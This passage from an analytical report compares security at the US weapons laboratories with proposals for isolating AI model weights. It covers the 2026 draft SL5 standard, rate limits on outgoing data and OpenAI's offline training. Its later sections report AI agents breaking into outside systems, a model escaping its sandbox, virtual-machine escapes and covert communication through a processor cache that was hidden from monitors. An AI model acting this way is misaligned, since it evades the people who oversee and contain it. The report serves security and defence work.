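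The rule on classified compilations offers little protection here, because a derivative classifier applies it only to documents that somebody submits for review. Nobody submits the whole contents of a protected network, and staff would not normally gather those four items in one place. But an intruder who copies thousands of files can gather them with a search program.

Stolen personal data has a similar use. Mark Rasch, a former head of the Justice Department's computer crime unit, told Waterman that a foreign intelligence service might value a list of visitors to a classified facility as "a source of leads" about who had access to secrets. He also thought the thieves might simply have taken whatever they found. A service could use such a list to find scientists to recruit or deceive, and stolen mail would help it write the next fake conference announcement in the style of a real colleague.

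The laboratories can reduce what a collection of unclassified records reveals. Los Alamos told Congress in 2008 that it would start buying computer equipment and software "blind", so that the supplier would not know which programme or person an item was for. It could apply the same idea inside its own network by replacing the names of weapons projects with numbers and deleting old calendars and travel records. But staff need to find one another's work, which would be tiresome on a network where nobody could connect an order with a project.

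### Whether anyone reached a classified network

The public record on the four cases is thin, especially on what left the networks.

| Case | Networks affected | Data known to have left | What officials said about classified systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Rain, about 2003–05 | Sandia's; zone not published | Not published for Sandia | Little in the public accounts |
| Los Alamos, 2007 | Yellow | "A significant amount"; contents not published | Break-in described as on the unclassified network |
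| SolarWinds, 2020 | Business networks, reportedly including Los Alamos and Sandia | Not published | Essential national security functions unaffected |
| SharePoint, 2025 | A very small number of Energy Department systems, including NNSA's | None known | No classified loss known |

Finding no evidence that classified data was taken is stronger evidence that none was taken if the laboratory was likely to notice a theft. Suppose that before an investigation there is a 10 per cent chance that an intruder took classified files. If the laboratory could detect nine in ten such thefts from its records, an investigation that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If it could detect only three in ten, the chance falls only to about 7 per cent.

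The detection rate is unknown, but the audits give reasons not to assume it was high. GAO found gaps in the scanning of Yellow, and Nextgov's *Los Alamos National Lab again under fire for weak computer security* (2009) reported that GAO had also found weak monitoring on the classified network. Another reason for doubt is that Carpenter discovered the scale of Titan Rain partly by chance. At the House hearing in September 2008, a member asked Borgia whether some breaches might have gone undetected. He answered "yes" and left the rest for a closed session.

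At that hearing, the laboratories' directors argued instead that such attacks did not put classified information at risk, because it was on networks with an air gap from the internet. The air gap is better evidence than a search that found nothing, because it does not depend on anyone noticing a theft.

However, files still go from unclassified machines to classified ones, so an intruder could have done damage on the classified side by altering a file that a scientist later sent across. No public evidence suggests that this has happened at the three laboratories.

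Classified information can also already be on the unclassified networks. Lee's archives were on the open partition for up to six years. In 2007, the year of the board members' messages, a Los Alamos scientist also sent highly classified information to the Nevada Test Site over unclassified networks, according to a list of incidents compiled by POGO. Anastasio told Congress that unauthorised disclosures of classified information at the laboratory had fallen by about half in two years, so they were still occurring. An intruder who copied a mailbox on Yellow could have obtained classified information without access to Red.

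After a break-in, the laboratory therefore has to check the classified network and also search the stolen unclassified files for classified information. In December 2007 Los Alamos said that forensic specialists were still working out what the intruders had taken. It does not appear to have published the result.

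## A 2026 draft standard for isolating model weights

The intruders at Los Alamos in 2007 took data from a network connected to the internet. An AI developer that keeps its model weights on such a network runs much the same risk. In March 2026 a group of security engineers published a draft standard that would put the most capable models on a separate network, as the laboratories do with weapons data. It builds on a scale of attackers and defences from RAND, a US research organisation.

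### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five groups by skill, money and staff. It then defined five security levels according to which group a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations and insiders |
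| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in how much effort the attackers make. A leading state can run more than 100 operations a year at level 4, but it rarely runs one at level 5.

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and seizing the building by military force. It interviewed 32 experts, 14 from AI companies, and asked for estimates of how feasible each method was for each group of attackers. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, so Level 5 depends on the estimates they agreed on least.

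RAND concentrated on weights partly because their size makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while its architecture (the plan of its structure) is small enough for an engineer to remember. RAND's Level 4 measures already included a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored.

Work on the lower levels is further along. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks that level down into 262 controls. The researchers believe a company could put them in place within six to 12 months.

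**Algorithmic secrets.** A developer also has to protect the techniques it uses to make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five-level approach to these techniques. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who obtained three years of unpublished improvements could reach the same performance with less than a twentieth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

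These techniques are in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so a company cannot lock them in one place. The study lists 44 ways they can leak. Its participants thought even the weakest attackers could easily exploit human weaknesses, such as careless talk at a conference. Los Alamos had the same problem with its board members' emails in 2007. The study's main remedy is to divide the information so that few people know all of it, much like the laboratories' need-to-know rule.

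### Who wrote the draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of the task force's standard. A company that followed it would have the buildings, equipment and staff ready, and could reach Level 5 within six months of deciding to. This version therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's levels, proposed a national programme with a similar aim.

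The draft lists Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA as contributors, with the caveat that they do not necessarily endorse all of it. It takes the form of additions to a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose framework the Energy Department also uses. The web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) counts 43 controls. The Task Force updated that edition on 4 June 2026 but did not change the version number (0.1), the network design, the rate limit or the list of open questions.

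The draft standard is designed to protect against an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is meant for models that can do much of a developer's AI research. The draft predicts that the value of such a model will come increasingly from internal research and less from sales to customers, and the design depends heavily on that prediction.

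| Draft standard | Counterpart at the weapons laboratories | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Network with no outside connections | Classified networks | Very similar; both use encrypted links between sites |
| Weight enclaves | Vault-type rooms; separate classified zones | No direct network link between enclaves |
| Signed code only | None published | Livermore users can bring in their own code |
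| Two-person approval | A classifier's approval of outgoing files | Covers operations on the weights themselves |
| Two encryptors in a row | NSA-approved encryptors | Two makers, but a lower grade of approval |
| Staging areas | Livermore's automatic transfer in | Screens for data that could corrupt a model |
| Limit on the rate of outgoing data | None | New |
| Company vetting | Q and L clearances | No government investigation |

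### Inside a weight enclave

The draft calls the isolated system the SL5 Network. Developers would train models there and use them internally, and the network may span several data centres and offices. It has no connection to the internet, but encrypted lines join its sites. Like Los Alamos's Red network, it is therefore air-gapped from the internet but not, under the government's definition, from the telephone companies' networks.

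Weight enclaves are isolated areas within this network. Only systems inside an enclave can work directly with the weights of a "covered" model, one that the developer has decided needs this protection. The draft calls the enclaves "air-gapped" too, but it uses the term more loosely than the government does, since code and requests enter the enclaves, and answers leave, through controlled connections.

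Suppose a researcher wants to try a new way of fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on a particular kind of data.

1. She writes the code on a computer in the wider SL5 Network, because the draft bans interactive programming inside an enclave.
2. The company tests the code and, if it passes, adds a digital signature.
3. The chips in the enclave check the signature and refuse to run anything without one.
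4. The training runs next to the weights, and she receives the results through the enclave's controlled exit.

Livermore lets scientists send their own programs to the classified side without anyone else reading the code. The draft is stricter because a program that can read the weights could also try to leak them. It addresses the problem Biba described in 1977, that secrecy rules alone do not stop a trusted user from running harmful code. But a signed program can still be harmful if testing misses the problem, as happened with the SolarWinds updates.

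Testing each program separately might also miss an attack that uses several. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could leak data by combining operations that are each permitted. They suggest making the chip check the order of operations, or allowing only fixed bundles that the company has already verified. They do not know whether either method will work for ordinary training and research.

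The rules are looser for experiments that AI models design and run. These experiments take place in confined machines outside the enclaves, and their code does not have to pass full human review. Without this exception, a developer using AI to run thousands of experiments would lose much of the speed it wanted.

The draft also calls for AI chips that can keep their memory private even from the computer that controls them. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely partly on the host computer's processor for this protection, and commercial designs do not try to withstand physical attack. Since chip makers must design such features in from the start, the draft recommends that developers negotiate with them years ahead.

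The rooms follow government standards for handling intelligence secrets, with alarms, interlocking doors, no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Racks that process covered models sit in shielded enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power. The shielding protects against the eavesdropping that TEMPEST rules address at the laboratories. The draft standard also gives a newer reason for it, which is that an advanced model might deliberately vary a computer's emissions to send a message.

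### People without clearances

A private company cannot grant government clearances, so the draft replaces them with five sensitivity levels. The company assigns each job a level according to its access to covered models and critical systems. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the government's own clearance questionnaire, and people at the top two levels and their references are also interviewed. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees at the third level and above must report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and above must also notify the company of travel.

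When vetting staff, the company can use only sources that a private employer may legally see. An applicant who had hidden a relationship with a foreign intelligence service might pass its checks but fail a government investigation that could consult secret files. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited. One of their main open questions is whether it can be enough, or whether the government must take part through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They are also unsure how to vet people who are not US citizens to the same standard, and how closely a company may monitor staff under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

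Two-person approval is meant to offset some of this weakness. Sensitive operations on the weights, or on the keys that protect them, need two authorised people, at least one from the top level. The company could enforce this by splitting a key so that neither can unlock the weights alone. An adversary would then have to recruit two people or deceive one of them. None of the three laboratories has published a general rule of this kind.

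The draft's access rules may be hard to follow in practice. The SL5 Network can be used only in secure rooms, and only people at the top level may be in those rooms without an escort. The draft describes that level as one for custodians of the weights. Read literally, though, the rule requires an ordinary researcher to reach the same level or be escorted all day. A company with hundreds of researchers would have to vet most of them as custodians, which would undermine the point of having five levels.

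The company would also certify its own buildings, whereas the laboratories need a federal official to approve their systems. The draft lists the value of self-certification as another open question.

### Data on the way in

The company must hold all outside data in a staging area, physically separate from its internal systems, until the data passes a check. Livermore's service also collects files before they cross, but the draft addresses a threat that a weapons code does not face. Training data can contain examples that teach a model to misbehave when it reads a particular phrase. An ordinary virus scanner can miss such "poisoned" data because it need not contain any program. An attacker could also write a document or piece of code to mislead an AI system that reads it later.

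Software therefore has to screen everything a model might take in, including text, pictures, sound and code. It quarantines anything it flags as suspicious or cannot process, and people decide whether to admit it. The company keeps samples of attacks and records which version of the detector checked each file, so that it can rescan old data when the detector improves.

People cannot review all of it. RAND repeated a rumour that the training data for GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, exceeded 10 terabytes. At the pace assumed earlier for a laboratory's classifier, one person working full-time would need about 55,000 years to read that much text. Even if the software flagged only one file in a hundred, reading the flagged files would take that person about 550 years. The draft lets a company review a sample of the quarantined files instead.

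Nearly everything therefore depends on the software, and Thiergart and colleagues say the best available detection is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. They still require the staging area and call for more research, but do not know whether that research will produce the breakthroughs they need. Until it does, the staging area will mostly catch known and careless attacks. It also gives investigators a record of what came in, which would help if a model later behaved strangely.

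### Limiting how fast data can leave

A classifier at Livermore can stop a file after reading it. The draft's most distinctive control works without anyone reading anything. Hardware at the enclave's exit limits how many bits can leave each second, however the software behind it behaves. If the size of the weights is S bytes and the limit is r bits a second, copying them out takes at least

t = 8S / r seconds.

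With 1 terabyte of weights and a limit of 1 megabit a second, t is 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, if the thief uses the line's whole capacity throughout. If legitimate results took up half the capacity, the theft would take about half a year. A company that discovered the intrusion in the third week would have lost less than a quarter of the file.

The hardware limit caps how much can be stolen even if nobody notices the theft, which is its main attraction. The laboratories' assurances after a break-in, by contrast, depended partly on detecting what the intruder had done.

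No laboratory appears to have a similar limit, and one would not help much. The limit protects weights only because they are far larger than nearly any other secret. Wen Ho Lee's files came to hundreds of megabytes, and 300 megabytes would leave through the same line in 40 minutes. A page describing a training technique would take a small fraction of a second.

Thiergart and colleagues state the assumption behind it, which is that covered models must be substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, they say, the company needs other controls. The draft leaves each company to set its own limit according to the size of its model and the threat it expects. The table shows what the choice involves, counting four bytes for each token, a piece of text of about four characters.

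| Limit | Time for 1 terabyte of weights to leave | Most text that can leave in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 2.7 billion tokens |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 27 billion tokens |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 270 billion tokens |
| 370 megabits a second | 6 hours | 1 trillion tokens |

The assumption fails in the last row. A service that sends its customers a trillion tokens a day emits about 4 terabytes, four times the size of the weights. Any limit high enough for those answers would also let an attacker copy out the weights in six hours. An attacker using just 1 per cent of the traffic to stay hidden could have the whole model in 25 days. Compressing the answers would let the company lower the limit, but even at a third of their size they would total more than a terabyte a day.

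Under the draft, the SL5 Network has no systems that the public can reach, so a developer could not sell access to a covered model from it. RAND noted in 2024 that common uses of these models require them to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. The Task Force's design suits a model that a company keeps for its own research.

Heavy internal use could strain the assumption too. If 10,000 copies of a model each write 50 tokens a second, together they produce 2 megabytes a second. That needs a limit of 16 megabits a second, at which the weights could leave in under six days. The draft suggests processing the output inside the enclave first, for example by removing the long working notes that many models write before they answer. If these notes made up nine-tenths of the text, the limit could fall to 1.6 megabits a second and the theft would take 58 days. The draft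 also suggests sending out only a plan for each experiment and having less capable models in the wider network carry it out.

A thief can also shorten the time by making the weights smaller. Storing each number less precisely often cuts a model to a quarter of its size with only some loss of quality, which would reduce the 93 days to 23. A company might also want to protect a small model, and a thief could copy out one of 20 gigabytes in less than two days.

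The limit does not apply to disks. A company must sometimes move a model to another site or keep a backup, so the draft requires larger transfers to go on encrypted physical media. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Weights moved this way depend on encryption and, like an approved tape at Livermore, on people following a procedure. The company has to keep the keys away from whoever carries the drive.

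A rival can also steal a model without copying its weights, by training an imitation on its answers. The draft includes this among the threats. The cap would slow the collection of answers, but a useful set of them can be much smaller than the weights.

### Links between sites, and training across them

Each weight enclave must be within a single physical facility. The draft does not specify whether an enclave needs its own building or only its own room or rack. A company may have several enclaves in different places, but it must not connect them directly.

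The draft is stricter about distance than the weapons laboratories, which have sent warhead calculations between states over leased lines for decades. It allows long-distance lines only for the wider SL5 Network. Each line needs at least two encryptors at each end, one behind the other, from different manufacturers. These encrypt the data twice, so an attacker who knows of a flaw in one company's product would still have to break the other's encryption. The idea comes from an NSA programme that lets agencies protect classified information with commercial equipment.

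Two encryptors are safer than one only if their weaknesses differ. If both manufacturers used the same flawed software, an attacker might get through both layers with one method. The draft also accepts equipment certified to a commercial standard, which it describes as lower than the NSA's Type 1 approval. It does so because Type 1 devices are available only to the government and its contractors. Whether the commercial standard is enough against the attackers the draft describes remains an open question.

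Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance line can be secure against those attackers, even with several encryptors. If none can, they say, training a model across several sites might become impractical.

In one common method of such training, each site uses different data to calculate how every weight should change, and the sites combine their changes before continuing. One full set of changes can be about as large as the model, so for the 1-terabyte example a single exchange at 1 megabit a second would take 93 days. Training usually needs thousands of exchanges, often only seconds or minutes apart. A company could shrink the changes or combine them less often, but it would have to reduce the traffic enormously to stay within the limit.

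The draft offers one alternative, which it calls speculative. The model would practise tasks separately at each site, learning from its successes and failures, and the sites would exchange encrypted disks once a day. A developer with all its chips in one place would not need this. But few sites can supply enough electricity for the largest training runs, so the rule might determine where some developers can build.

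Doubts about long-distance lines would also affect the company's offices. Under the draft, staff could reach the SL5 Network remotely from a place such as San Francisco. If encrypted links were not safe enough, they would have to work at the data centre.

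## Should AI developers copy the laboratories?

The draft standard sets out what an AI company would need to build its own version of the laboratories' classified networks. Whether a company should build one is a separate question, and the case for doing so depends on five premises.

1. Model weights resemble weapons data: they are compact and valuable, and nobody can recall a stolen copy.
2. The laboratories' tiers have kept outsiders away from the most sensitive data.
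3. A developer can do the work that needs the weights inside a closed zone.
4. A private company can supply what makes the tiers work, including clearances, criminal penalties, classification rules and counterintelligence.
5. The protection is worth the speed, openness and staff that the developer would lose.

Even advocates do not accept all five unchanged. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published Nevo's proposal for a national programme, does not expect companies to manage the fourth on their own, and wants the government to own the most secure sites. Critics who have worked at AI companies mostly object to the third and the fifth.

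### How far weights resemble weapons data

Stolen model weights are much easier to use than stolen weapon design codes. Someone who had stolen Wen Ho Lee's tapes, which held codes for designing thermonuclear weapons, would still have needed plutonium, factories and engineers to build one. A thief with model weights needs only enough computers to run them, and can rent those.

In a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that was studying the public release of weights, OpenAI described disrupting hackers who had used its models through its own service. If the weights had been public, it said, the hackers "could have hosted the model on their own hardware". OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to closed models, but the technical point is sound and also applies to stolen weights.

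Model weights lose their sensitivity much faster than warhead designs. The stockpile contains warheads designed decades ago whose details are as sensitive as ever. But if AI methods keep improving at the pace of 2012 to 2023, a rival could match today's model in two years with an eighth of the computing power. A developer might therefore need to guard a particular model for two or three years, and could then relax the controls on it. It would also have less reason to worry about an adversary recording encrypted traffic now to decrypt in 2050.

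This is limited comfort, since a thief can do a lot in two years. A model good at finding software flaws would be most dangerous in its first weeks, before defenders had fixed the flaws it could find. Falling costs also help only a rival with enough chips to train a model at all.

Weapons data and weights also differ in how people use them. A warhead design can serve its purpose while locked in a vault, because the warhead already exists. Weights are useful only while loaded in the memory of running processors, which must receive every question and send out every answer. So the first premise is broadly true of theft, but the comparison gives no reason to think weights are as easy to lock away as a design.

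### What the laboratories' record supports

The second premise is about outsiders, and it is consistent with the public record. No known intrusion at the three laboratories crossed from an unclassified network into a classified one. It is harder to tell how much of this is due to the separation of the networks, because the classified tier also has guards, vetted users and severe penalties.

The Yellow and Red networks at Los Alamos in 2007 can be roughly compared, because they belonged to the same laboratory, faced the same foreign adversaries and shared many users. Intruders took a significant amount of data from Yellow, and nobody has reported a theft by outsiders from Red that year. The comparison is imperfect because Yellow had several times as many users, the intruders may have found what they wanted there, and the government would be slower to admit a loss from Red. It still favours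 separation, because an intruder coming from the internet could reach Yellow but not Red.

People with clearances, such as Lee and the scanning clerk, committed the publicly known thefts from the classified side. An AI developer that expects a leading state to try to steal its weights has to expect that state to try to recruit people with access. Separate networks may even make recruitment more attractive, since they remove easier methods.

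Senator Warner's remark that Mythos had broken into classified systems may be weaker evidence against the premise than it seemed. *The Right Way to Deal With AI Data Centers* (2026), from the AI Daily Brief newsletter, reported that a US official had told Shashank Joshi of The Economist that Warner misunderstood the general he was quoting, and that "hours" referred to a controlled exercise. The newsletter also relayed a cybersecurity account's comment that testers in such exercises start with access to the classified network. The newsletter is a thin source, though its account fits AP's more cautious report. If the account is right, the exercise tested the inner controls and provides little evidence about whether an outsider could get in.

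Controls inside an isolated network matter even more to an AI developer than to a weapons laboratory. A warhead code only calculates, and only when someone runs it, whereas a capable model can search its network for ways out while its users believe it is working on something else. The laboratories' record doesn't show whether their controls would stop such a model.

### A finished model for cleared users

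The third premise covers very different kinds of work. A developer may want to run a finished model for a small trusted group, train a new model, or answer questions from the public.

Los Alamos has tried running a finished model on a classified network. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) agreed with OpenAI to install its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that entered service in 2024, and said it would move the machine to a classified network. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would deploy the model together. By 28 August 2025, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Venado was on the classified network and running OpenAI's o3 for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. The planned work included studies of how plutonium ages.

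Neither the laboratory nor NNSA explained in its announcement how the weights reached the machine or who controls them. A computer on a network like Red cannot send questions to OpenAI's servers, so a complete copy of the weights must be on the classified side. Staff probably handled the copy as an unusually large inward transfer, by one-way link or on a disk or tape. The laboratory's administrators must then have loaded the model onto a machine that they run.

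Whether they can also copy the weights is not public. OpenAI might have supplied the weights in a form that only Venado's chips can decrypt, or it might rely on a contract and the administrators' clearances. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* quoted OpenAI as saying that its own cleared researchers would give "careful and selective review of use cases". That review would let OpenAI influence how people use the model, but it wouldn't give OpenAI custody of the weights.

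A year into the partnership, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that the laboratories were seeing increased use of the models on Venado. This is weak evidence that the model is valuable, because use of a new service usually grows in its first year and the report came from the partners. It is better evidence that cleared staff can work with a large commercial model that has no connection to its maker.

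Venado is a poor precedent for protecting weights, however. OpenAI was selling access to o3 at the same time from data centres that had to be reachable from the internet, so a thief had no reason to start with the copy inside a weapons laboratory. The closed zone protected what users told the model. The materials scientist's question about a warhead component is Restricted Data, so she could not type it into the public version.

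The arrangement works because the researchers who question the model are inside the zone with it. Suppose 1,000 researchers each wanted 20 one-page answers a day on an unclassified machine. At two minutes a page, classifiers would need about 670 hours to review one day's answers, a full day's work for more than 80 people. The researchers avoid this by reading the answers inside the zone and bringing out only what they need for a paper.

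### Training in a closed zone

Researchers had trained models on Venado before the move. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) describes one with 3 billion parameters (weights) that predicts how materials break. It covers tungsten, steel, aluminium, shale and an explosive called PBX. Its training data came from physics simulations, most of which ran on Chicoma, an open-science machine. A model like this would be easy to train on an isolated network because the laboratory makes its own data and does not need the web.

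The three laboratories went further with a shared language model, and reached a prototype after about a year. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes the method, federated learning, which works like this:

1. Each laboratory trains its own copy of the model on its own data for one round.
2. Software collects the three sets of weights, but not the data.
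3. It averages them. If one weight has reached 0.12 at Sandia, 0.15 at Los Alamos and 0.18 at Livermore, a simple average gives 0.15 in the shared model.
4. Each laboratory receives the averaged model and starts the next round from there.

Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project at Sandia, said that commercial models often answer NNSA's specialised questions badly because they were not trained on the laboratories' data. The laboratories could not easily pool that data, so they moved the weights instead. One memorandum between the three computing programmes sets the rules for handling the data and transferring the weights.

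AI developers mainly want to protect their weights, whereas the laboratories treat the training data as the secret and can send the weights around. But weights can reveal the data they were trained on. A language model can sometimes repeat passages from its training, and the project's researchers are still working on ways to stop theirs from doing so. The logic of Bell and LaPadula's rules makes weights trained on Secret data Secret too. NNSA wants to train on classified datasets in future, which would put the weights in the classified tier.

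Federated learning also depends on fast links. A model the size of the fracture predictor takes up 6 gigabytes when stored at two bytes per weight. It would cross the laboratories' leased lines in about half a minute at the speeds Naegle reported, but would take 13 hours under the limit of 1 megabit a second used as an example earlier. That might be tolerable if each round lasted several days. However, the wait grows with the size of the model, so federated learning is not evidence that a developer could train its largest models across sealed sites.

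**OpenAI's offline web.** OpenAI provides the most relevant test of training models offline, because its models are far more capable than the laboratories' own. The company said on 23 October 2026 that it had removed live internet access for all its frontier models during training, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). It built an "offline world" from stored copies of web pages, where the models can practise browsing, searching and using applications. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems during the summer, and in September a model found a way out of the offline world through a configuration mistake.

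According to OpenAI's statement, the offline world and its stored web were already in place when the model escaped in September, though press reports tend to present them as the remedy. OpenAI strengthened containment afterwards. It set teams of its own agents to attack the research environment, and says that they found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing" their activity from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that were difficult to exploit or that the monitors would have noticed.

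The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, they also communicated through a processor's cache, its small store of recently used data, by changing the contents and timing how long data took to load. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and now watches for covert communication.

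Sharing a processor between virtual machines is riskier than sharing one was on Sandia's Paragon, where classified and unclassified work took turns. Virtual machines run at the same time, so one can affect how fast another works, and they could use this to communicate. A developer that wants to stop two models, or two groups of agents, from communicating probably needs to give them separate hardware.

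OpenAI's offline world resembles the laboratories' inward transfers, since material comes in and the models should have no way to send anything back. Both have the weakness that Biba described, but OpenAI is more exposed to it because it has copied material from the open web, where anyone can publish, whereas a laboratory scientist chooses the program she brings in.

Cutting off the models' Internet access is a much weaker measure than isolating the whole network. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections. Researchers also have to reach the system. OpenAI adopted the policy in response to models getting out, and a spy who took over a researcher's account would face different obstacles. In the laboratories'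 terms, OpenAI has built a protected network with a very strict rule about outgoing traffic.

It is also too early to know how offline training affects the models. OpenAI had resumed frontier training only on 1 October, about three weeks before the statement. It says that the live internet is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which implies that some testing still cannot be done in a closed zone.

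### Answering the public

The public cannot come inside the zone, and a limit on outgoing data high enough to let through answers to millions of customers would be too loose to protect the weights. The third premise therefore fails in this case, and better engineering is unlikely to change that, because developers are selling those answers and need to send them out in large volumes.

A developer could instead keep its strongest model inside and sell a weaker one. The laboratories do something similar when they publish a paper on tantalum but keep the warhead calculation classified. But developers often train the weaker model on the stronger one's answers. That is a transfer out, because a program that can read the protected weights helps write a file for the open side. Somebody would have to decide how much of the stronger model's ability may leave this way, and no equivalent of a derivative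 classifier's guide exists for that decision.

The company would also earn less, because its best model would make money only indirectly, by speeding up research, while a competitor sold a comparable one. Thiergart and colleagues expect internal research to become the main source of such a model's value, but a company that borrowed heavily to build data centres might not be able to wait for that.

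IFP proposes starting with the easiest case, in which the Defense Department or the Energy Department would pay for small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train large ones from scratch. The sites would serve government clients, and could take in a model in an emergency if its developer discovered after training that it was too dangerous to leave where it was. Judging by Venado, such a site seems practical. An emergency move would protect a model only if nobody had already stolen it, so the developer would also have to guard it well during training.

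### What a company cannot supply by itself

Contractors run all three weapons laboratories, so private operation is not the obstacle in the fourth premise. But these contractors have federal authority behind them. The government investigates their staff, classifies their information, approves their networks and prosecutes people who break the rules.

Companies have copied the parts that need no such authority. MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) reported that OpenAI gave researchers only the access their work required and needed several people to approve access to sensitive resources. A year later OpenAI went further, according to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*. Only vetted employees had been allowed to discuss the o1 model during its development, and only in parts of the office.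 The company kept critical systems offline, blocked internet connections that had not been specifically permitted, and put fingerprint readers on some doors. These limits on access are close to the laboratories' need-to-know rule.

**Clearances.** To strengthen private vetting, IFP suggests that two federal agencies, one for cybersecurity and one for vetting contractors, help design the screening. It acknowledges that this may require exceptions to employment law, and cites as a precedent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rules govern the vetting of staff at privately owned nuclear plants. Government vetting can also fail. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, had passed British security checks.

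An employee who steals weights can go to prison. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows up to 15 years for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. But prosecutors have to show that the thief acted knowingly and meant to benefit someone. Wen Ho Lee's one conviction required no proof that he meant to help anyone. An engineer who took home a disk of weights for convenience would probably lose her job and face a civil suit, and the company might prefer to settle quietly. The threat of prison is therefore weaker for the kind of carelessness that caused several of the laboratories' losses.

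Model weights are easier to classify than weapons data in one way, because nobody needs a guide to recognise them. It is harder to classify what people make from them, such as compressed copies, fine-tuned versions and weaker models trained on the original model's answers. A company can write rules for these, but the rules bind only its own staff and partners. The government can't easily apply its own classification system either. Restricted Data covers nuclear information, and the presidential order on National Security Information applies only to information the government owns, produces or controls. A company's weights would normally fall outside both unless the company was working under a government contract or Congress changed the law.

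**Counterintelligence.** A company that sees only the attacks on itself would struggle to recognise a campaign like Titan Rain. IFP wants the intelligence agencies to warn companies about plans to steal or sabotage their models, and to speed up clearances for key employees so that they can read the warnings. It also wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every three months by attacking them, including with an employee's credentials to simulate a rogue insider.

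For the most secure sites, IFP prefers copying the laboratories' legal form as well as their networks. The government would own the data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and a partnership with industry would run them. A federal owner could require clearances and bring in inspectors whom the company does not pay. A company that certifies its own network might never learn of its weaknesses. The laboratories' history suggests that independent inspection helps, but slowly, since Los Alamos sometimes took years to deal with what inspectors found.

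So the fourth premise is false for a company acting alone. It becomes plausible if the company works under a federal contract, but the company then gives up some control over who may work on or use its model.

### What the protection costs

In a post on its safeguards, OpenAI said that stricter security for its research environments, a milder form of isolation, had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The September pause alone lasted almost two weeks. This is the company's own account, and it gave no figure, but it would have little reason to tell investors about delays if there had been none.

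Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that full separation would be worthwhile. He told Fortune that physically cutting data centres off from the internet would mean stationing research teams at them, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* on the news site Lowyat.NET. InfoCom's Greek article *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) gives Iowa as his example and reports that he mainly doubts the change would be worthwhile for a company that made it alone.

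The secure remote offices in the draft standard would partly address the first point, if long-distance encryption is good enough. Researchers would still have to work in a guarded room without their phones, and they could not work from a laptop at home.

An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI, whose employment the company confirmed, has explained why it does not simply disconnect the models. According to InfoCom's summary, training draws on many different tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build, alter and test the environments in which it happens. At Livermore, by contrast, a scientist typically brings in a program, runs it many times and takes out a small result. Isolation is easiest when the work inside changes slowly. The engineer still described confining the models as tractable, though harder than it looked to outsiders.

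**Staff and openness.** Access for foreign staff would be as awkward for a developer as it has been for the laboratories. The developer would have to vet people whose records are in other countries or keep them away from its best model, and either choice would send some of them to competitors. Isolation also affects colleagues elsewhere, as Venado shows. In its first year the machine helped with research on disease treatments and the power grid as well as on materials. Once it was on the classified network, scientists without clearances had to use something else. Los Alamos National Laboratory planned another AI machine for basic science in 2026, which means paying for two machines.

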